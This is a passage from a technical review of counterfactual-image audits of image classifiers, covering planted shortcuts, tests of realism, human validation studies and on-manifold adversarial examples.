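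The change may also be an accident of one network's weights. Bender and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a smile classifier whose training pictures carried a copyright tag that was correlated with smiling. One diffusion method, DiME, changed the classifier's answer for 88.5% of faces, but only 12.4% of those changes carried over to a second network trained to imitate the first. The share was 14.8% for FastDiME and 55.9% for a third method, ACE. A search over thirteen named attributes can make far fewer kinds of changes, so it is less likely to find such quirks. Even so, a classifier trained on 720 pictures would be easy to retrain a few times to check whether every version misclassifies the same blond man.

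**Did only the named feature change?** AttGAN tends to change attributes together, and the 2022 face audit contains several signs of this. The hair became long as well as blond. The edited man smiles, although the thirteen attributes include only an open mouth, not a smile. Del Ser and colleagues also call brightness a deciding factor, though it is not on the list either. They printed each edited face with a contrast-enhanced copy, which suggests that the faces were hard to make out without the enhancement. Because the original and edited pictures differ in so many ways, the classifier's reliance on blond hair is only one of several possible explanations.

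The generator's training data makes this worse. AttGAN learned from CelebA, which has about sixteen blond women for every blond man. If it learned to make blond faces even slightly more feminine, as the older editor VAE/GAN did to a much greater degree, the audit would attribute the generator's bias to the classifier. Del Ser and colleagues set out to use separate pictures for the classifier and the generator, but that doesn't help, because both sets come from the same collection and share its correlations. (In the ImageNet audit even the pictures seem to overlap, since 1,281,167 is the size of the full training set, on which BigGAN was also trained.) A generator trained on as many blond men as blond women would make the audit more reliable.

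The founding papers judge whether a picture is realistic by the discriminator's score and the researchers' own visual judgement. Realism matters less for inferring bias than one might expect. An unrealistic picture can still show that a classifier responds to hair colour, though not that this response will cause problems with the pictures the classifier is used on.

Even if all three premises hold for Viggo Mortensen, they support a conclusion only about him. A network combines many features, so blond hair may change the classification of a man whose other features leave it uncertain but have no effect for a man with a heavy beard. With one anchor image, researchers cannot tell whether an effect is general or peculiar to that photograph. Choosing the image at random prevents them from picking a convenient example, but it does not make that face representative.

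Showing that a classifier relies on blond hair also doesn't show that it is biased. Given CelebA's counts, a classifier that gives some weight to blond hair will be right more often on CelebA than one that ignores it. The complaint is that it makes more errors on blond men, and the direct way to test this is to compare its accuracy on real photographs of blond men with its accuracy on everyone else. The 2020 audit had the data for this test available, since CelebA's standard test set contains 180 blond men, but the 2022 audit did not. A random sample of 900 CelebA faces would include about eight blond men, and the fifth held back for testing would include one or two. Edited faces are most useful in cases like this, where there are too few real examples to measure an error rate.

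Del Ser and colleagues also asked whether the edits conform to general logic for each task, and answered "Definitely". This adds little support, because they looked for an explanation after seeing each result, and almost any result would have had one. If the search had put a hat on the actor instead of glasses, they could probably have explained that too, using the counts for hats, alone or combined with blond hair. A stronger test would be to predict from the training data which edits will work before running the search.

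### Average effects over many faces

An auditor who wants to know about a classifier in general can apply one edit to many faces and average the result. If T is the audited classifier's probability of "male", *a*ᵢ the attributes of face *i*, δ the edit and x̂ᵢ the generator's version of that face, the average effect over *N* faces is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ [T(x̂ᵢ(*a*ᵢ + δ)) − T(x̂ᵢ(*a*ᵢ))].

The second term is the rebuilt face without the edit, so the formula removes the effect of passing the face through the generator. At two queries per face, a thousand faces would take 2,000 queries, fewer than half the number the 2022 search used on a single face. If blond hair changed the label for 30% of a thousand randomly chosen men, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, the auditor should also report how often the label changed in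 each direction.

Denton and co-authors took this approach in 2019, a year before the first founding paper, in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*. To audit a smile classifier, they generated many faces with a GAN, moved each one through the latent space in a direction associated with a CelebA attribute, and measured how the classifier's output changed across the whole set. Several attributes that should have no bearing on a smile affected the output. Using many faces solves the problem of the single anchor image but not the problem of side effects. If a generator adds long hair whenever it makes a face blond, averaging over more faces gives a more precise estimate, but of the combined effect of hair length and color.

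Balakrishnan and co-authors (2020) addressed the side effects in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*. They generated series of matched synthetic faces meant to differ only in chosen attributes, such as skin tone or hair length. Because the generator might not achieve this, they had people record the attributes they saw in the faces, and used those judgements in the analysis instead of the settings requested from the generator. If lengthening the hair also made a face look younger, the annotations would show it and the analysis could account for it.

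One audit tested gender classifiers on synthetic faces and compared the results with those of a conventional study that used photographs of real people. The conventional study linked errors to gender and skin colour, while the audit linked them to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The difference could be due to other attributes that varied with skin colour in the photographs.

AttGAN also changed the actor's hair length when it made him blond. Asking a few people to describe the edited faces would have been an easy way to find out how many of the blond men in the founding papers also had longer hair.

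### Planted correlations

Nobody knows for certain what a classifier trained on a natural dataset relies on, so researchers can't check an audit's findings against a known answer. To create a known answer, they can choose training images in which an irrelevant feature, called a shortcut, almost always predicts the label. They then confirm that the classifier has learned to use the shortcut and test whether an audit method detects it.

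Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built eight such training sets of 1,000 pictures each. In the *two-sided* sets, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the pictures. For example, most smiling people had a bold watermark in the corner and most others had a faint one. In the *one-sided* sets, only one class was skewed. For example, 2% of the blond people were men, while the people with other hair colours were half men and half women. This skew is similar to the natural one in CelebA but somewhat stronger.

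They then tried to repair each classifier with counterfactual images. SCE, one of the slow diffusion methods described earlier, edited the pictures until the classifier's prediction changed. A second network, trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert by selecting the edits that had altered the shortcut but not the feature that defines the label. They then trained the classifier further on those pictures with their original labels. This extra training could hardly have helped unless the edits had exposed the shortcut.

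The table shows five of the eight cases. The last two columns show accuracy averaged over four groups (each class with and without the shortcut), so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

| Task | Planted shortcut | Validation accuracy | Group average before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, two-sided | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
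| Smile, two-sided | Watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, one-sided | Gender | 89.0% | 76.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue, two-sided | Hospital's colour tint | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue, one-sided | Hospital's colour tint | 88.5% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

The cancer classifier in the fourth row was 99% accurate on held-out images with the same skew, but barely better than chance when the groups were weighted equally. Audits are meant to detect this kind of failure, which ordinary test accuracy did not reveal. The last row shows that an audit method can expose a tint in one dataset but fail to make use of the same tint in another. In that case, the edited images brought no improvement on average, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

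Delzer and Bender also found shortcuts they had not planted. When they grouped the blond-hair pictures by which parts had influenced the classifier, the groups often reflected background colour instead of gender. They suspected that background colour had become correlated with blond hair in their sample of 1,000 pictures. The same could easily have happened in the 2022 face audit, which used 900 pictures. AttGAN has no attribute for the background, so the search could not have tested for it.

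Other planted tests can be used to compare methods. In 2025, Bender and colleagues retrained a classifier on the edited pictures and measured the share of its errors that this removed. A negative number means the classifier got worse.

| Planted shortcut | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag (smile) | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Background brightness (square) | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
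| Hospital (cancer) | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

The researchers who ran the comparison also developed SCE, which won every time. For an auditor, how often the other methods failed matters more. Retraining on DiME's pictures made the classifier slightly worse, even though they had changed its answer in 93% of the cancer cases, a rate that would look excellent on its own.

The figures depend heavily on the set-up. In 2026, Bender and colleagues repeated the test with the square, training each classifier from four different random starts. DiME removed 69.1% of the errors and FastDiME 66.3%, compared with 9.3% and −3.3% the year before. SCE stayed close to its earlier result, at 90.6%. ACE averaged 38.8% with a standard deviation just as large, so its success depended largely on the random start. Rankings from a single run are therefore weak evidence, and the founding papers' audits were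 all single demonstrations.

The 2026 paper also tested whether DiDAE could find a planted shortcut with no prior information about it. In one experiment, each picture contained several three-digit numbers, and the classifier had to detect 128, which usually appeared with 713. Out of about a thousand candidate features, DiDAE ranked 128 and 713 at the top, and no other feature changed the classifier's answer. The second result matters as much as the first, because a method that also flagged fifty irrelevant numbers would be of little use.

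In the test with fireboats and lifeboats, the researchers planted the shortcut by filtering the training photographs according to whether they showed a jet of water, and DiDAE again ranked the shortcut first. After they retrained the classifier on pictures edited to vary the features they had judged misleading, its average accuracy over the four groups rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the gain came, as it should have, on boats without a jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. On a harder task, telling crocodiles from lizards against misleading backgrounds, the average rose from 57% to only 64%.

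None of these experiments tested the GAN-based search from the founding papers, so we don't know how well it detects planted shortcuts. A fair test would be easy to build from CelebA. One gender classifier would train on pictures in which nearly all the women and hardly any of the men wear glasses, and another on pictures in which glasses are equally common in both. Someone who did not know which classifier was which would then audit both on a few hundred faces. If the audit found reliance on glasses only in the first classifier, that would be good evidence that it detects what a classifier has learned. If it found the same reliance in both, the error would come from the generator or the search.

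## What counts as a realistic image, and who judges it

An audit that passed a planted test may still produce faces unlike any the classifier will encounter. Researchers have tested realism by showing thousands of generated pictures to paid assessors or medical specialists, who often rejected pictures that an automatic check had passed.

### Four tests of realism

In ordinary use, a realistic picture is one that could pass for a photograph of something real. Researchers have used at least four other tests in its place:

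- The discriminator gives the picture a high score, as in both founding papers.
- The picture has a high probability under the distribution of real pictures. Del Ser and colleagues define plausibility in these terms.
- A person can recognise what it shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call a picture valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task, even if it looks artificial.
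- Someone could make the change by hand. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser call an edit plausible if there is a reasonable probability that a human could produce it "without resorting to a computer program".

A picture can pass one test and fail another.

| Picture | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that a discriminator accepts, as in Clare and Correia's study | Discriminator score | Probability, recognisability |
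| A badly retouched photograph of a dog | Recognisability | Discriminator score |
| A real house number, too blurred to read | Probability | Recognisability |
| A cathedral under a white sky | Change possible by hand or by waiting | Probability under the 2022 training data |
| A convincing picture of a man twenty years younger | Discriminator score | Change possible by hand |

Unlike the others, the last test applies to the change rather than the finished picture. An edit that makes a man of forty look twenty may produce a realistic portrait, but he can't look like that at forty. Age is one of the thirteen attributes in the face audits, so the 2020 search could make edits that fail the 2020 definition. Read literally, the definition also rules out very little, because a good portrait painter can produce almost any face without a computer.

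The right test depends on what the audit is for. Del Ser and colleagues imagine three uses for their method. For a face-recognition login, the fourth test fits best, because users do log in wearing new glasses. In the search for new materials, a composite is plausible if a laboratory could make it. In product design, the designer may want an improbable shape.

High probability is not a reliable test of whether an image is realistic. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 throws is all heads, but that result would look suspicious because real runs contain about 100 tails. Similarly, a model of photographs can give a plain grey square a higher probability than any photograph. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) argues that a good generative model is not enough to measure realism, and that measuring it is much harder than generating realistic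 images. Theis proposes a "universal critic", a scoring function that needs no training against a generator, but acknowledges that it is not yet practical.

### The discriminator as judge

AttGAN's discriminator was trained only against AttGAN's own edits, so its training gave it no signal about flaws that never appeared in them. An audit can easily produce edits unlike those in training, for example by setting black and blond hair at once.

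If the generator were perfect, an ideally trained discriminator would give every picture the same output, making its realism score useless to the auditor. The score is most informative when the generator still makes obvious mistakes.

*Learning a Discriminative Model for the Perception of Realism in Composite Images* (2015) distinguishes detecting fake pictures from predicting which of them will look realistic to people, and attempts the prediction. A discriminator is trained to detect fakes, so it can give a picture a low score for a faint regular texture that no viewer would notice, or miss an obvious flaw. *Towards Pragmatic Semantic Image Synthesis for Urban Scenes* (2023) reports that a discriminator that scored whole street scenes relied on a small subset of visual cues. A discriminator that scored the scenes patch by patch did not lead the generator to produce realistic texture. The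 2022 shoe audit also used patch discriminators, with patches of 70 by 70 and 140 by 140 pixels.

Del Ser and colleagues count an edited image as plausible if its discriminator score is at most 0.5 below the anchor image's, and they use this threshold for all six GANs. The 2020 paper describes the discriminator's output as "soft-max", which would make it a probability, but the same sentence calls the difference between two outputs a Wasserstein distance, which implies an unbounded score. Even with probabilities, the threshold would be odd, because a probability of 0.5 means that real and fake are equally likely, but the threshold applies to a difference between two probabilities. If the anchor image scored 0.55, an edited image that scored 0.05 would pass, although the discriminator gave it a 95% chance of being fake.

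With a Wasserstein score, 0.5 has no fixed meaning. Training rewards the discriminator only for the gap between its average scores for real and edited pictures, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. That constant cancels out when the audit subtracts one score from another, but the size of the unit still matters. The unit depends on the limit on how steeply the score may change from one picture to the next, and so on how the programmer codes the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from −1 to 1, all distances between pictures become 127.5 times as large, and so do the scores of an ideally trained discriminator. The same edited picture would then have a difference of 51 instead of 0.4 and would no longer count as plausible.

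The target scores in GAN training, usually 0 for fake images and 1 for real ones, are arbitrary. *Real or Not Real, that is the Question* (2020) notes that they could just as well be −1 and 1. It also replaces the single score with a distribution over many outcomes, each of which may reflect a different criterion of realism.

An auditor can interpret the discriminator's score for an edited face by comparing it with the scores of real photographs that were not used to train the GAN. If a third of those photographs score lower than the edited face, its score is within the normal range for real photographs, but if none do, the discriminator has rated it as unrealistic. This comparison works whatever units the score is in, and it doesn't depend on whether the anchor image has a high or low score.

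### Could the search exploit the score?

The search tries 5,000 candidates and favours those with good scores. If all the candidates looked equally real and the discriminator's scores differed only through random error, the top-scoring candidate would rank first only because of that error. Its score would be about 3.7 standard deviations too high if the errors were independent and normally distributed. Candidates in an evolutionary search descend from one another, so their errors are not independent and the overestimate would be smaller, but the score would still be too high.

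The search can exploit weaknesses in the discriminator, and the Pareto front doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm always keeps the candidate with the best realism score. The discriminator sometimes rates an edited face above the real photograph. Del Ser and colleagues interpret this as high confidence in the edit's plausibility, but an edited photograph can hardly be more real than a real one, so a much higher score may just as well mean that the search has found such a weakness.

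The risk is probably smaller with thirteen attributes than with a latent code of a hundred numbers or more.

Neither founding paper tests whether the search exploits the discriminator. The nearest evidence is the scribbles that passed as plausible in the second digit audit, but the erased digits added to the dataset could also explain them. A direct test would be to train a second discriminator from a different random start, keep it out of the search, and use it to score the images on the finished front. If it scored them as much less realistic than the first discriminator did, the search probably exploited the first.

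### Automatic checks compared with people

Riccio and Tonella compared two automatic checks with human judgement on test pictures that five programs generated for classifiers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative model, as the GAN-based audits do. DeepJanus redraws the outline of a digit.

The three tasks were classifying handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet images. Each program produced 100 pictures of the digit 5 for each of the first two tasks. For ImageNet, each produced 20 pictures of pizza, except DeepJanus, which could not handle such complex images. The tested classifiers misclassified all 1,080 pictures.

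Both automatic checks use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds pictures badly when they are unlike those it was trained on, so each check sets a limit on how poor a reconstruction can be before the picture counts as invalid. DAIV uses the limit that best separates the task's pictures from an unrelated set, such as pictures of clothing when the task is digits. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training pictures, and Riccio and Tonella set its limit so that it would reject only one in 10,000 of those pictures.

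They then recruited 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two assessors looked at each picture and either chose a class or answered that it showed none. The researchers excluded pictures on which the two disagreed about validity, which left 914.

The automatic checks passed 84% of the pictures and agreed with people's judgments 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted about nine in ten of the 914 pictures, so a rule that accepted everything would have matched those judgments about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way.

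The checks did worst on the pictures they were supposed to catch. People rejected 95 pictures, of which DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, but SelfOracle rejected nearly everything DeepJanus made for that task, including 46 house numbers that people could read.

For DeepXplore's digits, the checks' results were almost the opposite of people's judgements. People accepted 75 digits and rejected 18, while each check passed all 18 of the rejected digits and rejected at least 60 of the 75 accepted ones. Riccio and Tonella explain that the training digits all have a pure black background, which DeepXplore disturbs. People ignored the resulting grey specks, but the specks affected the autoencoder's result. DeepXplore also turned some digits almost completely white or black. Nobody could read those, but the autoencoder can probably reconstruct a nearly uniform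 picture easily.

On ImageNet, both checks passed every picture, including six that people rejected. The autoencoders had learned so many small visual features that they could rebuild almost anything, even a jumble of unrelated parts.

None of this tests a GAN's discriminator directly, but a discriminator also learns from the pixels of one dataset. Unlike SelfOracle's limit, the 0.5 threshold was not set using real images.

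### Does the correct label survive the edit?

A picture may be recognisable but have a different correct label from the original. For each program, the next table gives the percentage of pictures that people found valid and the percentage of those valid pictures that kept their original label.

| Program | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
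| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Sinvad's house-number images are the clearest warning for GAN-based audits that a realistic image may no longer match its original label. People judged 67 of them valid, but only about six still showed a 5. In one, the 5 had become a convincing 1. The classifier was right to stop answering "5" when the image no longer showed a 5, so a report that counted all these images as failures would have been mostly wrong.

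A search that pushes an image towards the point where the classifier changes its answer is likely to change people's answers too, because people and a good classifier change their answers at nearly the same point. House numbers are small and blurred, so a slight change can be enough. A gender classifier may carry the same risk, because faces vary gradually between those that most viewers call male and those that most call female.

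The ImageNet results suggest one remedy, which is to keep the values inside the network within the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations does this and Sinvad does not, though both used BigGAN, the generator from the 2022 crab audit. All twenty of Feature Perturbations' pizzas were valid and kept their label. The assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's, and rejected four of those. Riccio and Tonella think the limit on internal values explains the difference. However, it didn't prevent changed labels on house numbers, and twenty pizzas are a small sample. The assessors also had only four possible answers for ImageNet: pizza, the classifier's wrong answer, some other object or no object.

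Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared generators more fairly by using the same evolutionary search with each one. They tested variational autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model on five tasks. The search changed a latent code, kept it within the range seen in training, and stopped as soon as the classifier made an apparent mistake. Because of Riccio and Tonella's findings, they skipped automatic checks and had 364 participants judge the pictures, again with two people per picture.

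These are their counts for GANs and the diffusion model, using the larger of two starting steps. *Wrong* is the number of pictures to which the classifier did not give the original label. *Valid* is the number of those pictures that people could recognise, and *kept* is the number of valid pictures to which people still gave the original label.

| Task | GAN: wrong | Valid | Kept | Diffusion: wrong | Valid | Kept |
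|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96 | 67 | 42 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 83 | 30 | 15 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 69 | 22 | 5 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 85 | 71 | 23 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 99 | 86 | 44 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Overall, people confirmed 129 of the 432 apparent errors from GANs (30%) and 38% of those from the diffusion model. The rest included pictures whose validity the two assessors disagreed about, so not all of them were false alarms. Riccio and Tonella dropped such pictures altogether, which partly explains their higher validity figures. Even so, an auditor who reported every changed answer as a failure would lack confirmation for most of them. Starting with steps a tenth as large made little difference for the GANs, where people confirmed 28%.

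The diffusion model did better than the GAN on photographs and worse on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it had trouble with grey digits because it was first trained on colour pictures. Its lead on ImageNet may be partly due to extra training specifically on teddy bears and pizza. The researchers also write that it preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts are 37 and 5, so it preserved 32 more, or about seven times as many.

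### Can people tell that a picture is generated?

Some altered pictures look artificial even though people almost always label them correctly. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, altered pictures from StyleGAN, an earlier version of the generator in the cathedral audit, until a classifier failed. They changed either the "style" numbers, which control features such as colour and viewpoint, or the "noise" numbers, which control fine detail. Three people labelled each of 4,800 altered pictures of rooms, buildings, cars, cats and other subjects. The majority label was correct for 99.2% of the pictures, including 98.7% of those with style changes and 99.7% of those with noise changes.

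This result is far better than those for house numbers. The classes were easier to tell apart and, guided by the classifier's gradients, the method usually took two to ten small steps. An auditor without access to the gradients may need larger changes.

In a second test, people judged whether pictures were real or generated. They called 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered pictures real, compared with 74.3% of those with changed noise and 70.8% of those with changed style. The alterations lowered this rate by less than four percentage points. The test also included 2,400 real photographs, but the paper does not report how often people called them real, so it is unclear how convincing the generated pictures were in absolute terms. A rate of 76% for the photographs would mean that StyleGAN's pictures were nearly indistinguishable from them, while 98% would mean that people often spotted the generated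 ones.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, avoided this problem with an odd-one-out test. They used a diffusion model to edit photographs of the retina to make healthy eyes appear to have diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, or diseased eyes appear healthy. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three pictures of the same class at a time, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds. Someone guessing would pick the generated picture a third of the time.

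The participants found the fake 36.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.7% to 41.1%. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the fake, they recognised about one in twenty, or about one in eight at the top of the interval. Ophthalmologists picked out pictures made by an older method without a diffusion model 90.4% of the time.

The same approach was less convincing for OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina. Ophthalmologists spotted generated scans of every type more often than chance, including 66.7% of the diseased eyes that the model had edited to look healthy. Those edits filled in cavities left by the disease but did not restore the retina's normal thickness. The AI researchers were significantly worse at spotting the generated scans. For specialised images, the people who built the system can therefore miss flaws that are obvious to an expert.

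Ilanchezian and colleagues edited pictures to change their label, and also tested whether doctors would give the new one. Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or diseased, and were right for 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference, and the researchers had chosen generated pictures that more than five participants had taken for real. Some participants in the two tests were also co-authors.

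### Claims without a test

Maryam and colleagues' results cast doubt on Nesmachnow and Toutouh's untested claim that people could correctly classify all the pictures in their study. Both studies used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Maryam and colleagues' assessors judged only 42 of 96 GAN digits and 5 of 69 GAN photographs to be valid pictures with unchanged labels. The two studies used different GANs, so the rates may differ, but it is very unlikely that all of Nesmachnow and Toutouh's several million pictures would pass the same check.

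Poursaeed and colleagues tested their images carefully with people, but one of their claims goes beyond those tests. Gowal and co-authors had suggested that coarse changes to a generated picture might alter its correct label. Poursaeed and colleagues reject this, saying that such changes do not alter labels such as gender. They also show pictures of men that a classifier took for women, and the reverse. Because participants judged no faces, the study's 99.2% result does not support the claim about gender.

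The founding papers have no human test either. Del Ser and colleagues plan to bring human feedback into the search in later work.

### What a sound check would include

An auditor could have people judge a random sample of the edited faces from many anchor images. The judges should know the subject area, have no part in the project and not see the classifier's predictions. At least three should look at each face and say, separately, what gender they would assign, with "can't tell" as an option, and whether the picture is real or generated.

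The sample should also contain untouched photographs and faces that the generator has rebuilt without an edit. If people call 95% of the photographs real, 75% of the rebuilt faces and 72% of the edited ones, most of the loss comes from the generator rather than the edit. The figure for photographs is needed to interpret the other two.

The judges' answers about gender determine how many failures the auditor can claim. Suppose the classifier changes its answer from "male" to "female" for 100 edited faces. If most judges still see a man in 60 of them, see a woman in 25 and can't decide on the other 15, the audit has found 60 errors. The report should also include the 15 faces that the judges couldn't decide on, because dropping them would make the method look more reliable than it is.

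The 2020 definition allows a more direct check, at least for hair and glasses. The auditor can photograph volunteers with and without a blond wig and run the classifier on both photographs. If the prediction still changes, the failure does not depend on the generator or on anyone's opinion of how realistic its images look.

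## How demanding realism changes the failures found

An audit that accepts only realistic pictures will not report the errors that a classifier makes on adversarial noise. The auditor would lose little if both kinds of error had the same cause, because a developer who fixed one would also fix the other. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that the causes differ. Their argument has four steps:

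1. Ordinary adversarial noise takes a picture off the data manifold.
2. Classifiers also make errors on pictures that stay on the manifold.
3. Such on-manifold errors are failures to generalise, meaning to apply what the classifier learned from its training pictures to new ones.
4. More training data reduces on-manifold errors but barely affects errors caused by noise.

The tests used handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CelebA faces labelled male or female and shrunk to 56 by 48 pixels. They also used FONTS, a collection made for the study that contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The manifold of FONTS is known exactly, unlike that of photographs, because the procedure that draws the letters was written for the study.

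### Noise leaves the manifold

To measure how far a noisy letter was from the manifold, Stutz and colleagues looked for the most similar image that the FONTS procedure could produce. They almost always got back the original letter. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the noise, which happens when the noise is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They had no exact manifold for digits, so they used a flat surface through each digit and its 50 nearest neighbours, and got the same result.

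Random noise would also be nearly at right angles to the manifold, because the pictures have 784 pixels but a letter in a given font can vary in only six ways. More than 99% of a random direction's length would point off the manifold for the letters, and about 97% for the digits. The measurements therefore show that adversarial noise leaves the manifold, but not that it does so more than random noise would.

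There is a theoretical reason to expect gradient-based attacks to leave the manifold of real pictures. Training makes the classifier's loss low on real pictures, so moving along the manifold should hardly change the loss. The loss then rises fastest in a direction that points off the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient moves in that direction. Stutz and colleagues prove this for a loss that is constant on the manifold near the picture. That assumption rules out nearby on-manifold errors, so the proof applies only where the classifier has learned its task well.

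### Errors that stay on the manifold

Let p(*y* | *x*) be the probability that picture *x* has label *y*, according to the true distribution of pictures and labels. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example for a picture with label *y* as an altered version *x*′ for which

f(*x*′) ≠ *y*, but p(*y* | *x*′) > p(*y*′ | *x*′) for every other label *y*′.

The classifier gives a different answer even though the original label is still the most probable one. The founding papers have no such condition.

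The definition is awkward for a gender audit because an ambiguous face's most probable label depends on who is in the collection. About 94% of the blond faces in CelebA are women, so an ambiguous blond face counts as female, and a classifier that labels it female makes no error. To count that label as an error, an auditor would have to assume a population in which blond hair is equally common among men and women.

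Nobody can calculate these probabilities for real photographs, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class. Like AttGAN, each one has an encoder, which supplies the code *z*, and a decoder. The attack looks for the change ζ to the code that solves

max L(f(dec(*z* + ζ)), *y*), with no entry of ζ larger than η.

Here L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability, and η is 0.3. The search follows the gradient of the loss, so it needs more access to the classifier than an outside auditor has.

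A generator trained only on men's faces should keep producing men's faces, however the code changes. When the researchers trained one generator on all the digits, some edits changed which digit the picture showed. AttGAN was trained on both men and women, so the face audits lack the safeguard of training on a single class.

The attack produced changes that a person could name, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues also found these errors much harder to obtain than errors from noise.

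### Which errors more data removes

To test the last two steps of the argument, Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 pictures, five times for each size, and attacked them in both ways. As the training set grew, the error rate on ordinary test pictures and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. The two rates were closely related for letters and digits, and less closely for clothing, where the generators were less accurate. They conclude that on-manifold errors are ordinary test errors found by an attack.

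Noise that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 fooled the classifiers about equally often whatever the size of the training set. For letters and digits, this was also true when the researchers computed the noise on one classifier and tried it on another, where it succeeded much less often. This suggests that the noise was not simply too strong for extra data to make a visible difference.

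Adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from noisy pictures with their correct labels, did help against noise. However, the classifier then needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training with on-manifold examples instead improved accuracy on ordinary pictures, especially when there were few training pictures and the generator was good.

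If this argument holds, a realistic failure reflects something the classifier has not learned about its task, and it can occur in ordinary use without an attacker. More data may fix it if the data includes enough of the cases the classifier gets wrong. The experiments added pictures from the same distribution, so they do not show that a larger collection would remove a spurious correlation. If only 2% of the men in the larger collection are blond, hair colour will be just as useful a shortcut. If an audit finds that the classifier mislabels blond men, the developer has a reason to collect more pictures of them.

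The evidence is weakest for faces. Stutz and colleagues saw the same trends on CelebA, but their generators produced poor faces, and they acknowledge that most of the on-manifold examples were not very realistic. An unrealistic face may lie off the manifold, so some of these errors may be more like those caused by noise than those caused by a real attribute such as blond hair.

### Are realistic errors harder to find?

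Later experiments with better generators complicate the claim that on-manifold errors are harder to obtain. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers for digits, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet, either by adding noise to the pixels or by changing a generator's latent code. They trained some of the classifiers to resist one or both attacks. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each classifier still labelled correctly under attack.

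| Training | Digits: noise | Digits: code | CIFAR-10: noise | CIFAR-10: code | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Against noise | 95.5 | 15.5 | 50.2 | 8.5 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Against code changes | 2.1 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Against both | 95.7 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 28.5 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are the stronger kind. For classifiers with ordinary training, the table supports this only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two percentage points. The comparison also depends on how large a change each attack may make, and changes to pixels and changes to a code have no common unit.

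A fairer comparison limited noise of a fixed size to certain directions. Accuracy fell to 12% when the noise could use only the 500 directions in which the CIFAR-10 training pictures vary most, and to 22% when it could use only the 500 in which they vary least. However, 500 directions are a generous approximation of the manifold, since Pope and colleagues estimated that even the ImageNet manifold has no more than 43 dimensions.

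Both studies used gradients and could change the whole code. An audit that can adjust only thirteen attributes has far fewer ways to cause an error. It may sometimes find none that looks convincing, as happened in the 2022 search for a crab image that would be classified as pyjamas.

The middle rows of the table matter more to an auditor. The digit classifier trained against code changes classified 96.8% of images correctly under that attack but 2.1% under noise. It would pass a demanding audit with generated pictures, yet almost any attacker with access to its gradients could defeat it. A good result in a GAN-based audit is therefore weak evidence of resistance to noise, which a developer worried about attackers has to test separately.

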